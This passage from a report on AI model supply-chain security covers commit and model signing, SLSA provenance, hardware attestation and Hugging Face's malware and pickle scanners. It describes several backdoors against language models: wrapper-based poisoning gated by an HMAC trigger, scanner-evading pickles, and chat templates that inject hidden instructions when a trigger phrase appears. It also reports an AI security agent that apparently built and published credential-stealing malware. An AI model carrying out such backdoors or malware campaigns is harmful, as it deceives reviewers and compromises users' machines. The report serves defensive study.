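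IBM calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change. Its instructions mention version 1.0.1 of the program but install 1.1.1, and the signing address is in lower case in the text but has capitals in the command. If the check is case-sensitive, only one spelling will work. A user whose check fails should rule out causes like these before suspecting an attack.

### Signed commits and the "verified" label

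Developers can also sign Git commits, and the word "verified" beside a commit on Hugging Face refers to this kind of signature.

A commit signature covers the text of the commit, which links to every file in the repository through a chain of object IDs. Most of these IDs still depend on SHA-1. The user needs the Git repository to check the signature. An OMS signature covers the files' digests directly, so the user can check it against any folder that contains the right files, even one that didn't come from a Git repository.

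The label exists because Git accepts any author name in a commit. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* gives the example that anyone can commit as Elon Musk, and GitHub will link the commit to his profile. Signing with GPG, an older program for encryption and signatures, solves this problem. The author creates a GPG key with the same e-mail address as their Hugging Face account, uploads the public key to the account and signs commits with the private key. Hugging Face then shows one of three results.

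| On the page | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified | The author signed the commit, and Hugging Face could verify the signature |
| Unverified | The commit has a signature that Hugging Face could not verify |
| No label | The commit has no signature |

Hugging Face's "verified" label connects a commit to a key, and the key to an account. It doesn't mean that anyone at Hugging Face examined the model, confirmed the account holder's real name or found the weights harmless. Anyone who opens an account and uploads a key can get the label, so readers still have to decide whether to trust that person, although Hugging Face tells authors that the label lets others be confident that commits come from a trusted source.

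The guide covers only commits that people sign on their own computers. It doesn't explain what the label means for commits made through the website or with Hugging Face's Python library, which many people use to upload models. One clue is Hugging Face's *doc-build / hub*, a repository that an automated account updates. Its commit history has "verified" next to each entry, but the page doesn't identify the key. In a similar case, GitHub signs commits made through its web interface with its own key and marks them as verified, according to its *About commit signature verification*.

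Hugging Face may well do the same. That would explain why even tiny test repositories, such as KGolden's 440-byte example, have the "verified" label, since few people would set up GPG for a test. If so, the label on such a commit shows that Hugging Face received the upload from someone logged in to the account. The developer would have signed nothing, and an intruder who controlled Hugging Face's signing key could produce the label too. Hugging Face's documentation doesn't settle the question, so users shouldn't assume that the label stands for a signature made with the developer's own key.

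Users can check a commit's signature independently with `git verify-commit`, but the command needs the author's public key. In the forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user complained that the command and the website gave different results because some of the keys weren't available anywhere. The reply was that Hugging Face had discussed publishing users' keys but had no such feature and no date for one. Unless that has changed, a user must either get the key from the author or trust the result on Hugging Face's website.

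### Who signs models

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, and claims that the catalogue was the first major model hub to do so. The catalogue displays a "Signed" badge, and users can check the signatures with the `model_signing` program and NVIDIA's certificate.

NVIDIA illustrates the badge with a 131 GB version of Llama 3.1, a model developed by Meta. Users check the signature against NVIDIA's certificate, so a valid signature shows that NVIDIA published these files but doesn't show whether Meta released the same weights.

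Users who follow the instructions also download the certificate from NVIDIA's servers. Getting the model and the certificate from the same company at the same time provides about as much assurance as copying a digest from the download page. As with a digest, a copy the user saved earlier is better evidence.

Other adoption looks tentative. IBM's Granite signatures are experimental, and HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the standard, described Google as still prototyping. Version 1.0 of `model_signing` came out in April 2025, and version 1.1.1, released that October, was still labelled "Alpha". Its developers designed it to let hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle check signatures at upload and show the result on the model's page, but in April 2025 Red Hat still listed integration with Hugging Face as a future hope.

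The user with a 4-bit GGUF copy on a laptop probably has no model signature to check. Even if the developer signed the original weights, that signature doesn't match the converted file.

### The cost of hashing very large models

Checking the signature takes almost no time, but computing the digests takes longer because the program has to read every byte of the model. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that an ordinary processor needs several minutes to compute the SHA-256 digest of a 100 GB model. Their estimate is plausible because Gan and Ghodsi took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, which is about 6.4 GB at four bytes per weight. At that rate, 100 GB would take nearly seven minutes.

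A delay of several minutes is minor for a single download but more serious for a company that starts new servers whenever demand rises or checks dozens of model versions a day. According to Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs, such checks can take hours of computing time.

Both teams propose to do the hashing on the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model. SHA-256 normally works through a file in order, which leaves most of a GPU idle. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, instead divides the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes them all in parallel and combines the results in a hash tree, as Xet does. Their fastest version ran between 11 and 269 times as fast as the ordinary method. The 269 figure is for SHA3, a newer hash function. With SHA-256 it was at most 30 times as fast, because modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256 that already made the ordinary method quick.

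Spoczynski and Melara promise even faster checks, at less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That would require reading over a terabyte per second, roughly the memory speed they give for a GPU, so this figure is best read as a limit rather than an expected speed.

Hashing on the GPU also improves security by shortening the time between checking the weights and using them. When the main processor checks a file before the GPU loads it, an attacker may be able to change the data in between, much as the Diffusers attack exploited the time between a check and a download. However, `sha256sum` can't reproduce the GPU digest, just as it can't reproduce a Xet hash, so the signer and verifier have to use the same method.

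### What happens to the files nobody signed

A developer might sign only the weights because of these burdens and because files change often. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested what an attacker could do with the remaining files. They left the models alone and changed the wrapper (a script that prepares the prompt and processes the model's answer) and a metadata file with settings for the wrapper.

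The attack works only if the two files fit together, which is why its name contains "conjunctive". The attacker hides a harmless-looking piece of text, the marker, in the wrapper W, and stores two values in the metadata:

a = HMAC(k, marker)

h = SHA-256(N(W))

HMAC is a hash that also depends on a secret key k, so nobody without k can compute it. N removes comments and surplus spaces, so trivial edits to the wrapper don't matter. When the wrapper runs, it computes both values again. If both match the metadata, it changes the model's answer; otherwise it passes the answer on unchanged. The key isn't in either file and has to come from the settings of the computer that runs the wrapper. A reviewer who opens both files sees only two meaningless strings in the metadata and no readable trigger in the wrapper.

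Arif and colleagues ran the attack on fifteen language and vision-language models. For ethical reasons, they kept the altered answers harmless, and in the main experiment the wrapper only added a visible banner. The two-part condition gave the intended result every time. Some later formatting and parsing steps removed the banner, so it didn't always appear in the final output. For the five models in the main experiment, the table shows the share of cases in which the manipulation was still visible or active, with 1.00 meaning every case.

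| Model | No defence | Partial signing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.94 | 0.82 |

In the last column, which the paper labels "SigStore", the signatures covered the weights, containers or packages but not the wrapper or the metadata. A signature can't detect changes to files it doesn't cover, so this result isn't evidence that Sigstore signatures fail most of the time. It's also unclear whether signing caused the drop from the first column, since the condition in the wrapper worked exactly as before.

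Arif and colleagues conclude that a signature covering the whole bundle, including the wrapper and the metadata, blocks the attack "by construction". This follows from how signatures work, so it doesn't depend on a measured success rate. Changing either file changes its digest, so the file no longer matches the signed list, and a user who checks before running anything will see the mismatch and stop.

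Ordinary tests would be a poor substitute for that check, because the wrapper barely affected the models' scores on most benchmarks. On SST-2, which tests whether a model can classify text as positive or negative, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 90.8%. The wrapper slowed the models by less than 0.5%.

The experiment doesn't fully represent real attacks. An attacker must get the secret key onto the victim's computer, and one who can do that may have simpler options. The wrapper was also less successful at changing more than an answer's appearance. It could reorder recommendations in only about 17% of cases and sources in under 1%, mostly because the answers contained no suitable list.

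Signing the whole bundle, wrapper included, protects users only if they check that the signature is the original developer's and if the wrapper came from that developer. In the scenario that Arif and colleagues describe, an attacker uploads a changed bundle and users take it for the official release. The attacker could sign that whole bundle, and the signature would be valid. The wrapper may also come from another source, such as an example notebook or a third-party package, which the model developer's signature doesn't cover. In addition to signing, Arif and colleagues propose a program that compares the wrapper with a trusted digest each time it runs. They also say that industry already has effective integrity policies, but that people who run models locally rarely use them.

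### A valid signature on a harmful model

Some descriptions of model signing overstate what it can do. Red Hat says one purpose of signing is to protect against the poisoning of models and datasets, and an NVIDIA diagram shows "trusted" as the result of a successful check. Sigstore describes its program more carefully, referring to tampering after training.

The signing program hashes whatever files it receives. If an attacker planted false examples in the training data, the developer will sign the resulting weights in good faith, and every user's check will succeed. The check will also succeed if a saboteur inside the company, like the intern at ByteDance, changes a model before the company signs it. A malicious publisher can also sign a model with a backdoor, and may want to, because the signature proves to users that they have received the publisher's exact files.

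A signature makes it harder for the signer to deny responsibility. If a signed model is found to be harmful, investigators can show that the holder of a particular key or account approved those exact files, and users can check whether they have the same ones. This gives a well-known company a reason to be careful about what it signs, but it has little effect on someone who signs with a new account.

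A signature remains valid after the developer withdraws a model. Sigstore designed its bundles so that users can check them long after the certificate has expired. If the developer discovers a backdoor and withdraws the model, a copy on a mirror will still pass the check, and users will have to learn of the withdrawal some other way.

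## Provenance records: what is claimed about how a model was made

A valid signature shows who approved a model's files, but not how they were made. A provenance record supplies that history. It might list the training code, base model, datasets and computers used.

With provenance records, a company can have software enforce rules about which models it runs. It might accept a model only if a particular training service produced it from the developer's official code, and reject any model whose record lists a banned dataset. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends such policies.

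The records also help after something goes wrong. If a model turns out to be biased, auditors can work back through its record to the dataset or processing step responsible. If researchers find a backdoor in a popular base model, a company can search its records for that model's digest, then for the digests of models fine-tuned from it (trained further for a particular purpose), until it has listed every affected model. *SLSA for Models*, a demonstration from the Sigstore project, mentions that users can similarly look up which models need retraining when a training framework has a vulnerability.

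Provenance can expose attacks too. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for securing the process of making software, and Google was already recommending it for models in October 2023. SLSA's examples include the attack on Codecov, in which an intruder used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where users downloaded the real one. A provenance check would have revealed that the file didn't come from the expected code and build process. Similarly, someone who steals a model developer's hub login can upload new weights, but can't get the developer's training service to sign a provenance record for them unless the login also works there.

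### The parts of an attestation

Provenance records usually have the same in-toto layout as model signatures. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement consists of a subject (the files, each with a name and a digest), a claim type (a label programs use to determine how to read the claim) and the claim itself. The signer signs the whole statement.

Verifiers match an attestation's subject to a model by digest alone, so the attestation still applies if the model is renamed, and an attacker can't make it apply to other weights by giving them the same name.

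The claim in an ordinary model signature is little more than a list of files, but in-toto allows arbitrary metadata, so a signer can claim much more. The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes integrity claims (this model has this digest), provenance claims (this process made it from these inputs) and property claims (it reached this score on a benchmark). A named party makes each claim. Users decide whether they trust that party, check the signature, and withdraw their trust if a claim turns out to be false.

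Provenance claims usually use SLSA's format. SLSA calls any process that turns input files into output files a "build", so a training run counts as one. One part of the claim describes the build, including the user's settings and the input files, which SLSA calls dependencies. The other part identifies the builder and the particular run. *Build Provenance and Attestations*, by VirtusLab, points out that the label for this type of claim still ends in "v1" under SLSA 1.2, so a "v1" label doesn't mean that a record is out of date. VirtusLab also warns against treating the format as evidence, since anyone can put false information in a correctly formatted record.

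### A record for a fine-tuned model

An invented company fine-tunes an open model on its customer-support tickets, using a rented training service. The service fetches the company's code and the base model, hashes the base model and starts the code. The code then downloads the tickets and reports their digest to the service. When the run ends, the service signs this record, shown here in simplified form:

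```
Subject
  model.safetensors         SHA-256 4e1a…

Type of claim
  SLSA provenance, v1

Claim
  Training code             commit 9c07… of example/support-bot
  Passes over the data      3
  Base model                SHA-256 b83d…
  Dataset "tickets-2026"    SHA-256 07fe…
  Note on the dataset       "All customers consented"
  Builder                   Example Training Service

Signer
  Example Training Service
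```

The entries look equally solid, but the evidence for them differs.

| Entry | Evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Output digest | The verifier can check it | Anyone with the file can hash it |
| Training code | The builder observed it | The service fetched this commit and started it |
| Passes over the data | The builder observed the setting | The service passed on the number, but the code may have ignored it |
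| Base-model digest | The builder observed it | The service fetched the file and hashed it |
| Dataset digest | The producer asserted it | The company's own code reported it |
| Note on the dataset | The producer asserted it | The service had no way to find out |
| Builder and signer | The verifier can check them | The signature matches the service's public key |

For facts the builder observed, the verifier can confirm that the service signed the record but must trust the service to have recorded them correctly. *package v1*, the documentation of a software library for such records, therefore defines the builder as everything that people must trust to run the build faithfully and record its provenance. For a cloud service, that includes the hardware, the administrators and the company that runs it. If the invented company had used its own computers and signed the record itself, outsiders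 could check only the output digest and the signature, and would have to trust the company for everything else.

The commit ID is probably the most useful entry, because a verifier with access to the repository can read the code. The code might ignore both the base model and the tickets, download a finished model from somewhere else and save that as its output, and every digest in the record would still be correct. SLSA lets the user's own build steps report the output digest. This does little to weaken security, because a build can always copy a file from elsewhere and output it as if the build had produced it.

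### The SLSA build levels

SLSA version 1.2, released in November 2025, has two tracks, one for builds and a new one for managing source code (SLSA, 2025). SLSA's *Build*, an overview of the build track, defines Level 0 as having no guarantees and sets three levels above it.

| Level | What the build service must do | What it takes to forge a record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automatically generate a record of the builder, the process and the main inputs; a signature is optional | Almost nothing |
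| 2 | Run the build on hosted infrastructure, not on someone's workstation; generate and sign the record itself | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| 3 | Also isolate each build from every other, and keep the signing key out of reach of the user's build steps | Exploiting a vulnerability, which most attackers can't do |

SLSA Level 1 catches mistakes, such as a release built from a commit that isn't in the official repository. Level 2 deters people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired. Level 3 also protects against insiders and stolen credentials while the build is running. Level 3 is achievable for ordinary software. Smith (2025), in *Supply Chain Robots, Electric Sheep, and SLSA*, reports that it became the target for most releases at the software company SAS Institute, and that it takes significant investment.

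The rules are weakest on dependencies, the part of the record where a model's datasets would appear. At Level 2, the user's own code may supply the list of dependencies, as it did in the invented example. At Level 3, the service must generate or verify every field, apart from the exceptions allowed at Level 2. Both levels require only "best effort" in making the list complete, so a genuine Level 3 record can leave out a dataset.

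Checking the level doesn't rule out a hostile model, because an attacker can rent time on a reputable training service, train the model there and receive a genuine Level 3 record for it. To reject that model, the verifier has to know what the record should contain, such as code from the developer's official repository. Knowing this doesn't help if the developer is the attacker. SLSA explicitly excludes organisations that deliberately make malicious software, though it can reduce the risk from a rogue employee in an honest organisation.

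A SLSA level also applies only to a single build, not to its inputs. A model fine-tuned at Level 3 may start from a base model with no provenance. SLSA's developers chose this so that projects could improve without waiting for all their suppliers. Users who care about the base model have to find and judge its record separately.

### Why long training runs fit poorly

SLSA was designed for software builds, which typically start on a clean machine and finish within minutes or hours. But training a large model can use thousands of machines for weeks.

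SLSA treats all the machines used in a build as one build environment, and Level 3 requires a fresh environment for every build. In a long training run, some machines will fail, and engineers will replace them and resume from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained weights. The service could count the whole run, including restarts, as one build, but it would then have to keep the whole cluster isolated throughout. It could instead count each restart as a new build that takes the last checkpoint as an input. The verifier would then need an unbroken series of records, because anyone with access during a gap could swap in a different checkpoint.

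Engineers also intervene during training, for example by changing a setting after a bad stretch or skipping a batch of damaged data. At Level 3, the service may allow such remote influence only if it records every interaction as a parameter of the build. Training could meet this requirement in principle, but every intervention would have to go through the service's log.

A developer can avoid these difficulties by training outside the trusted platform, but the record then no longer shows how the model was trained. Level 3 doesn't stop a build from using outside computers. A short job on a hosted service could start the training on the developer's own cluster, wait for it to finish and collect the weights. The service would issue a genuine Level 3 record, having observed only the collection of the weights.

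With ordinary software, independent parties can repeat the build instead of watching it, and check whether they get the same bytes. But few organisations could afford to repeat a large training run, and small differences in how machines do arithmetic would usually lead to different weights anyway.

Provenance is much easier to record for small training jobs. *SLSA for Models* trains a model in a single automated workflow on GitHub and delivers it with a provenance record. The project is a proof of concept, and its approach would suit a small fine-tuning job better than training a large base model.

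### Model cards, bills of materials and two proposals

Users are more likely to come across a model card than an attestation. A model card is a description for human readers, usually in `README.md`, that often covers training data and test results. The publisher can write anything in it. If a signature covers the file, readers can tell who approved the text, but the signature doesn't make the text more likely to be true.

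A bill of materials puts similar information into a form that programs can read. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, and has a version for machine learning that lists a model's components. SPDX is an international standard, ISO/IEC 5962:2021, but the 2021 standard doesn't cover everything SPDX now offers for AI. Chainguard's *Securing the machine learning supply chain* describes support for datasets as a later addition.

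SLSA's developers considered using these formats for provenance and decided against it. A bill of materials lists a finished product's components in detail, mainly so that people can look up vulnerabilities and licences. A provenance record is less detailed, but it comes from a service that handled the build. This difference matters more for models than for programs. An analyst can often find a software library inside a finished program and compare it with the list, but nobody can read the datasets from a weight file, so that part of the list depends on the publisher's honesty.

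The Coalition for Secure AI's paper proposes that the model's signature also cover this information. It describes three stages of maturity. A developer first signs the files, then links each model's signature to those of the models and data it came from, and finally adds structured claims that software can check against a policy. Existing tools are mostly at the first stage. In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues said they hoped to add details such as training-data sources and the hardware used to the OMS signature format. Three months later, the coalition still described signed provenance as an aim for future releases.

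The paper's recommendation of OMS isn't independent, because Maruseac, one of its editors, also leads the OMS project. The paper also overstates some of its claims. It claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", but gives no legal argument, and a claimant could use a signed record as evidence against the producer.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) is a more ambitious proposal, submitted as a draft to the IETF, which develops internet standards. It calls for separate signed records for the training data, the weights, any quantized copy, the deployment on a server and every answer the model gives. Each record contains the hash of the one before, so an auditor could follow the hashes from a single answer back to the training data.

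| Document | Standing |
|---|---|
| Model card | A convention; the publisher chooses the contents |
| CycloneDX | A published specification from OWASP |
| SPDX | An ISO standard since 2021, with later additions for AI |
| The Coalition for Secure AI's paper | Approved by the coalition's governing board in September 2025; explicitly not on the standards track |
| Sharif's draft | One person's proposal, with no formal standing at the IETF; expired on 2 October 2026 |

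C2PA, a group best known for its work on labelling photos and videos, offers another format. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* covers credentials for models and training datasets.

### What hardware attestation adds

All the records so far require trusting a person or company to report the facts. Hardware attestation shifts some of that trust to the maker of a processor. Liu and Tsai describe it as hardware signing a statement of which program ran on which inputs. In a typical design, the processor holds a private key that the manufacturer certifies and the machine's owner can't read. For training, it would work roughly as follows.

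1. The processor loads the training program into protected memory, which other software on the machine can't read or change, and hashes the program.
2. The program hashes the data it reads and the weights it produces.
3. The processor signs the results:

   s = Sign(processor's key, H(program), H(data), H(weights))

4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares H(program) with the digest of a program that somebody has reviewed.

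In the invented record, this would prevent the company from training on one set of tickets and reporting the dataset digest of another, because the reviewed program would compute the digest from the data it actually used. An administrator at the training service couldn't falsify the digest either.

The verifier still has to trust the manufacturer to certify only genuine processors, and assume that nobody has extracted a key or defeated the memory protection, for instance through physical access to the machine. The reviewers also have to be right that the program trains on everything it hashes and on nothing else. In a large run, the graphics processors that do most of the computation need the same protection, and so do the connections between machines. One unprotected machine could contribute altered numbers to the final weights.

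Standards in this area are at an early stage. A SLSA draft proposes adding a track for checking the components of the build platform itself. Sharif's draft has a field for hardware evidence only in the deployment record, where it concerns the server that runs the finished model. The records for training data and weights have no such field, so an auditor who followed the whole chain would still have only the developer's word that the listed data produced the weights.

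### What a dataset digest establishes

A dataset digest in a signed record shows that the signer named one particular sequence of bytes. Anyone with a copy of the dataset can hash it and check whether it is the one the signer named. This is useful for public datasets, which often exist in several versions under the same name.

A dataset hash in a provenance record doesn't establish that training used those bytes. That requires evidence from a system that monitored the run, such as a build service that fetched the data or a processor that attested that the program read it. The hash also doesn't establish that training used nothing else, which would require evidence about all the inputs.

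The digest also doesn't show that the contents are lawful, accurate or free of planted material. In the sample record in Sharif's draft, the developer fills in and signs separate fields stating that the whole dataset is licensed and that a statistical screening flagged no documents. But the digest would be equally valid for a dataset full of stolen or poisoned text.

A dataset's digest covers only the bytes that the signer hashed. Some datasets are lists of links to pictures or web pages, and a digest of the list stays the same when the linked content changes. Developers usually filter, shuffle and convert their data before training, so a digest of the original download doesn't match the data that the training program read. The verifier then needs a record of those steps.

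Sharif proposes a finer-grained digest that lets a developer disclose part of a private dataset. The developer hashes each document separately, combines the hashes in a hash tree, and records only the root, the tree's final hash. To prove that a document was in the dataset, the developer supplies it with the few hashes needed to recompute the root, while the other documents stay secret. For the 15 million documents described in the sample record, a proof needs at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes, since 2²⁴ is about 16.8 million.

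Such a proof shows that the developer listed a document, but doesn't show that training used it. The method can't prove that a document is absent from the list unless the developer discloses the full list of hashes. An author who suspects that a developer copied a book therefore depends on the developer's cooperation.

A digest of a training dataset has some value even if outsiders never see the data, because it commits the developer to one version. If a court or regulator later demands the data and the developer hands over a cleaned-up copy, the digest won't match. But the developer can still claim to have lost the data, and could have recorded the digest of a clean dataset from the start.

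## Scans: what inspecting the files can find

A scanner reads a model's uploaded files and looks for known malware, or for instructions that could run code when someone loads the files. Signatures and provenance records exist only if the publisher makes them, and few model publishers do. A scan needs no help from the publisher, so it works just as well on an anonymous upload or an abandoned model.

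A hub can also scan everything it hosts. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 the security company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. JFrog (2026), whose scanner Hugging Face also uses, counted 495 malicious models on the hub. Neither a correct digest nor a valid signature from the attacker would have exposed any of them.

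The two totals are far apart, probably because the companies count different things. Protect AI flags any code that could run on loading, whether or not it does harm, on the grounds that attackers can make harmful code look innocent. The company doesn't say how many of the 51,700 models were malicious.

### Antivirus signatures

An antivirus program compares files with a database of known malware. A database entry, confusingly also called a signature, may be the digest of a whole malicious file or a sequence of bytes that occurs in every known copy. Hugging Face runs ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program.

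This method catches reused malware only if somebody has already found it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Android RAT Uses Hugging Face to Host Malware* describes a campaign in which attackers stored a malicious Android app on Hugging Face and built a new version about every 15 minutes. All the versions did the same thing, but each had its own digest, so any list of digests would always be out of date. The repository had received more than 6,000 commits in about 29 days when the security company Bitdefender examined it.

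### Reading a pickle without loading it

Hugging Face acknowledges that ClamAV doesn't cover attacks through pickle, so its hub checks pickle files separately. This check works because a program can read a pickle's instructions without carrying them out. Python's `pickletools` module does this, and it lists five instructions for a harmless pickle that holds one sentence.

| Instruction | Effect on loading |
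|---|---|
| `PROTO` | Sets the version of the pickle format |
| `FRAME` | Gives the length of the part that follows |
| `SHORT_BINUNICODE` | Creates the text "data I want to share with a friend" |
| `MEMOIZE` | Keeps the text for possible reuse |
| `STOP` | Ends the process and returns the text |

None of the five instructions imports or calls a function, so loading this file can only produce the sentence. If someone adds a call to `exec`, the list also contains a `GLOBAL` instruction that imports `exec` and a `REDUCE` instruction that calls it. A scanner can find both instructions without loading the file.

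The pickle scan collects the name of every function that a file imports and compares the names with a list. An import alone proves little, because ordinary PyTorch files also import functions, for example to rebuild their tensors. A denylist flags only functions that someone has marked as dangerous, so it misses dangerous functions that nobody has listed. An allowlist flags every function that nobody has approved, including the harmless but unusual functions of a new model. Hugging Face maintains its lists on a "best-effort" basis and tells users that the scan isn't foolproof.

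Scanners built for models check more than the imports. Protect AI's Guardian unpacks archives within archives and covers several other formats, such as those of the machine-learning frameworks Keras and TensorFlow. According to the JFrog page in Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* documentation, JFrog's tool extracts any code it finds in a model and analyses what the code would do, to reduce false alarms.

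### What Hugging Face scans and what its labels mean

As of July 2026, Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* and neighboring pages listed three scans by Hugging Face and two by outside companies. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025), which collects the verdicts of many antivirus programs, announced that Hugging Face would also display its results.

| Scan | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Malware scan (ClamAV) | Known malware of any kind |
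| Pickle scan | Suspicious imports in pickle files |
| Secrets scan | Passwords and access keys that uploaders have left in their files |
| Protect AI's Guardian | Ways to run code on loading, in several model formats |
| JFrog | Harmful code inside model files |
| VirusTotal | Malware known to other antivirus companies |

The secrets scan mainly protects the uploader. The Protect AI page in Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* documentation mentions only public repositories, so private ones may get fewer checks. VirusTotal also keeps copies of files. HiddenLayer analyzed the repositories left over from the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face and notes that researchers with a VirusTotal subscription can still get every file.

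Hugging Face runs its malware scan on every file at each commit, which can take a few minutes. A file with neither an "ok" nor an "infected" badge may be waiting to be scanned or still being scanned, or the scan may have failed, so its status is unknown. If any file is unsafe, the hub shows a warning for the whole repository until the owner removes the file. But the earlier commit still contains the file unless the owner also rewrites the history, so a user who pinned that commit would still download it.

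A Hugging Face user's collection of deliberately unsafe samples, *malicious-models-repo*, shows how these labels look in practice. In spring 2025 the page displayed a warning about six unsafe files. For one of them, a 67-byte pickle, it listed the detected import, `posix.system`, which runs operating-system commands. The commit that added the files was correctly labeled "verified", because that label concerns only the commit's signature.

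A warning doesn't block the download. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, May 2026) described a repository that Hugging Face had flagged as unsafe but left publicly available. Loading its weight files ran shell commands, collected information about the computer and contacted outside servers.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested Hugging Face's combined scan labels and found that the hub displays the most severe verdict from any of its scanners. This helps when only one scanner notices a problem, but it also means that one scanner's false alarm decides the label. The test models included harmless Keras models with a Lambda layer, which contains custom Python code. Protect AI flagged them, and JFrog, which aims to avoid false alarms, still marked them "Unsafe", so the hub did too.

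None of the scanners supported Skops, a format for models made with the Python library scikit-learn, yet the Hugging Face hub labelled two malicious Skops files "Safe". Hugging Face may have fixed this since, but the case shows why users should check which scanners examined a file, especially one in an uncommon format.

### How pickle scanners have failed

In January 2025 ReversingLabs, a security company, reported two malicious models that Hugging Face had not flagged. Both gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded them. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, a screenshot of the scan results showed that ClamAV and Protect AI had found no problem and that the pickle scan apparently hadn't recognised the file as a pickle. The publisher had compressed the files in an unusual way, which probably explains the failure. The compression also prevented PyTorch's standard loading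 function from opening them, so they look more like a trial run than a serious attack.

ReversingLabs then found a more general weakness in PickleScan, the tool used for the pickle scan. PickleScan checked that the whole file was valid before looking for dangerous functions. Python runs each instruction as it reaches it, without checking the whole file first. If a pickle had a harmful call near the start and was damaged further on, PickleScan reported an error but didn't warn about the call, while Python ran the call before failing.

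Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours of the report and changed PickleScan to handle damaged files. By then the models had been online for more than eight months, judging by the screenshots in Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025).

Later that year JFrog found three more flaws in PickleScan and presented them in *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025). The flaws fall into two classes, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PickleScan Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Supply Chains* rates each flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

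- **The scanner and the loader treat the same file differently.** In one flaw, PickleScan went by a file's name when deciding what type of file it was. In another, PickleScan and PyTorch reacted differently to an archive with checksum errors, so PyTorch could load a file that PickleScan had failed to inspect.
- **The denylist has gaps.** The third flaw let a file use dangerous functions without a match in PickleScan's list.

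SC Media urged users to update to version 0.0.31. JFrog's advisory on the file-name flaw, *XRAY-720936* (2025), confirms that all earlier versions are affected. JFrog sells a competing scanner, but its findings led to official vulnerability records and a fix.

The first class will be hard to eliminate. A scanner can reliably find everything PyTorch would run only if it reads every file, including broken ones, exactly as PyTorch does, and PyTorch changes between versions. New denylist entries can close known gaps, but Python has very many functions and attackers need only one unlisted function.

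Recent measurements suggest that PickleScan is fairly good at recognising known attacks. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) tested it on 84 files labelled malicious and 252 harmless ones. PickleScan missed five of the malicious files, one of which actually contained no harmful code. It also flagged 16 of the harmless files (6.3%) because they used `getattr`, a common Python function that attackers can misuse to reach other functions. Another tool in the comparison flagged 91.

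The same paper proposes ModelShield, which monitors what a model does when it runs. ModelShield raised no false alarms but missed 37 of the 84 malicious files, partly because some did nothing harmful during the test. An attacker can often delay the harmful behavior, so this approach works better alongside file scans than in place of them.

A test like this can also hide failures if it leaves out files that a scanner couldn't read. *DITTO* (2026), which compared scanners on 1,051 pickle models, therefore reports coverage, meaning how much a tool scanned, separately from its rates of missed and false detections. Some of its harmless models came from files that Hugging Face had labelled "Unsafe" or hadn't scanned.

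### Malicious repositories without malicious weights

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's November 2026 findings on a small campaign in which an AI agent apparently built and published the malware. On 24 November a new account uploaded what looked like a version of Llama 3.2. It had three ways of running hostile code: Python files that the configuration pointed to, two malicious pickles, and a chat template that tried to break out of its restricted engine. The code collected passwords and access keys from the computer it ran on and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository.

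Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine that had made it, presumably as a test. The stolen data showed that the machine was running ARTEX, an agent for offensive security work, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as its model. The data also included the agent's API key and database password. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent.

Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model with no weights. It had no pickle files for the pickle scan to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The hostile code was in ordinary Python files, which run if the user loads the model with `trust_remote_code`. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

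The case is stronger evidence about the scanners' coverage than about the agent's skill. Many repositories include custom Python code, which can legitimately read files or use the network. A scanner that flagged every such action would flag many honest developers' code. To avoid that, it has to determine what the code is for.

The harmful program may not be on the hub. According to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, JFrog found at least 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (pages that host small applications) and 201 model repositories in a campaign that led people to malware on an outside website. Some of the model repositories were empty, so a file scan would find no malware in them. To catch these, the hub has to look for suspicious links and accounts.

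### Poisoned chat templates

A hostile chat template can do harm without running any code on the user's computer, just by adding instructions to the model's input. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested this on 18 models from seven families. They left the weights unchanged and replaced the original template T with a version T′ that checks the user's latest message for a trigger phrase:

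T′(conversation) = hidden instruction + T(conversation), if the message contains the trigger

T′(conversation) = T(conversation), otherwise

The model receives the same text as before, and therefore behaves as before, unless the trigger is present. In that case, it receives the attacker's instruction in the place reserved for the operator's instructions, which models learn to treat as authoritative. The attacker only has to publish the altered GGUF file and wait for a user to type the phrase.

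In the main experiment, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions.

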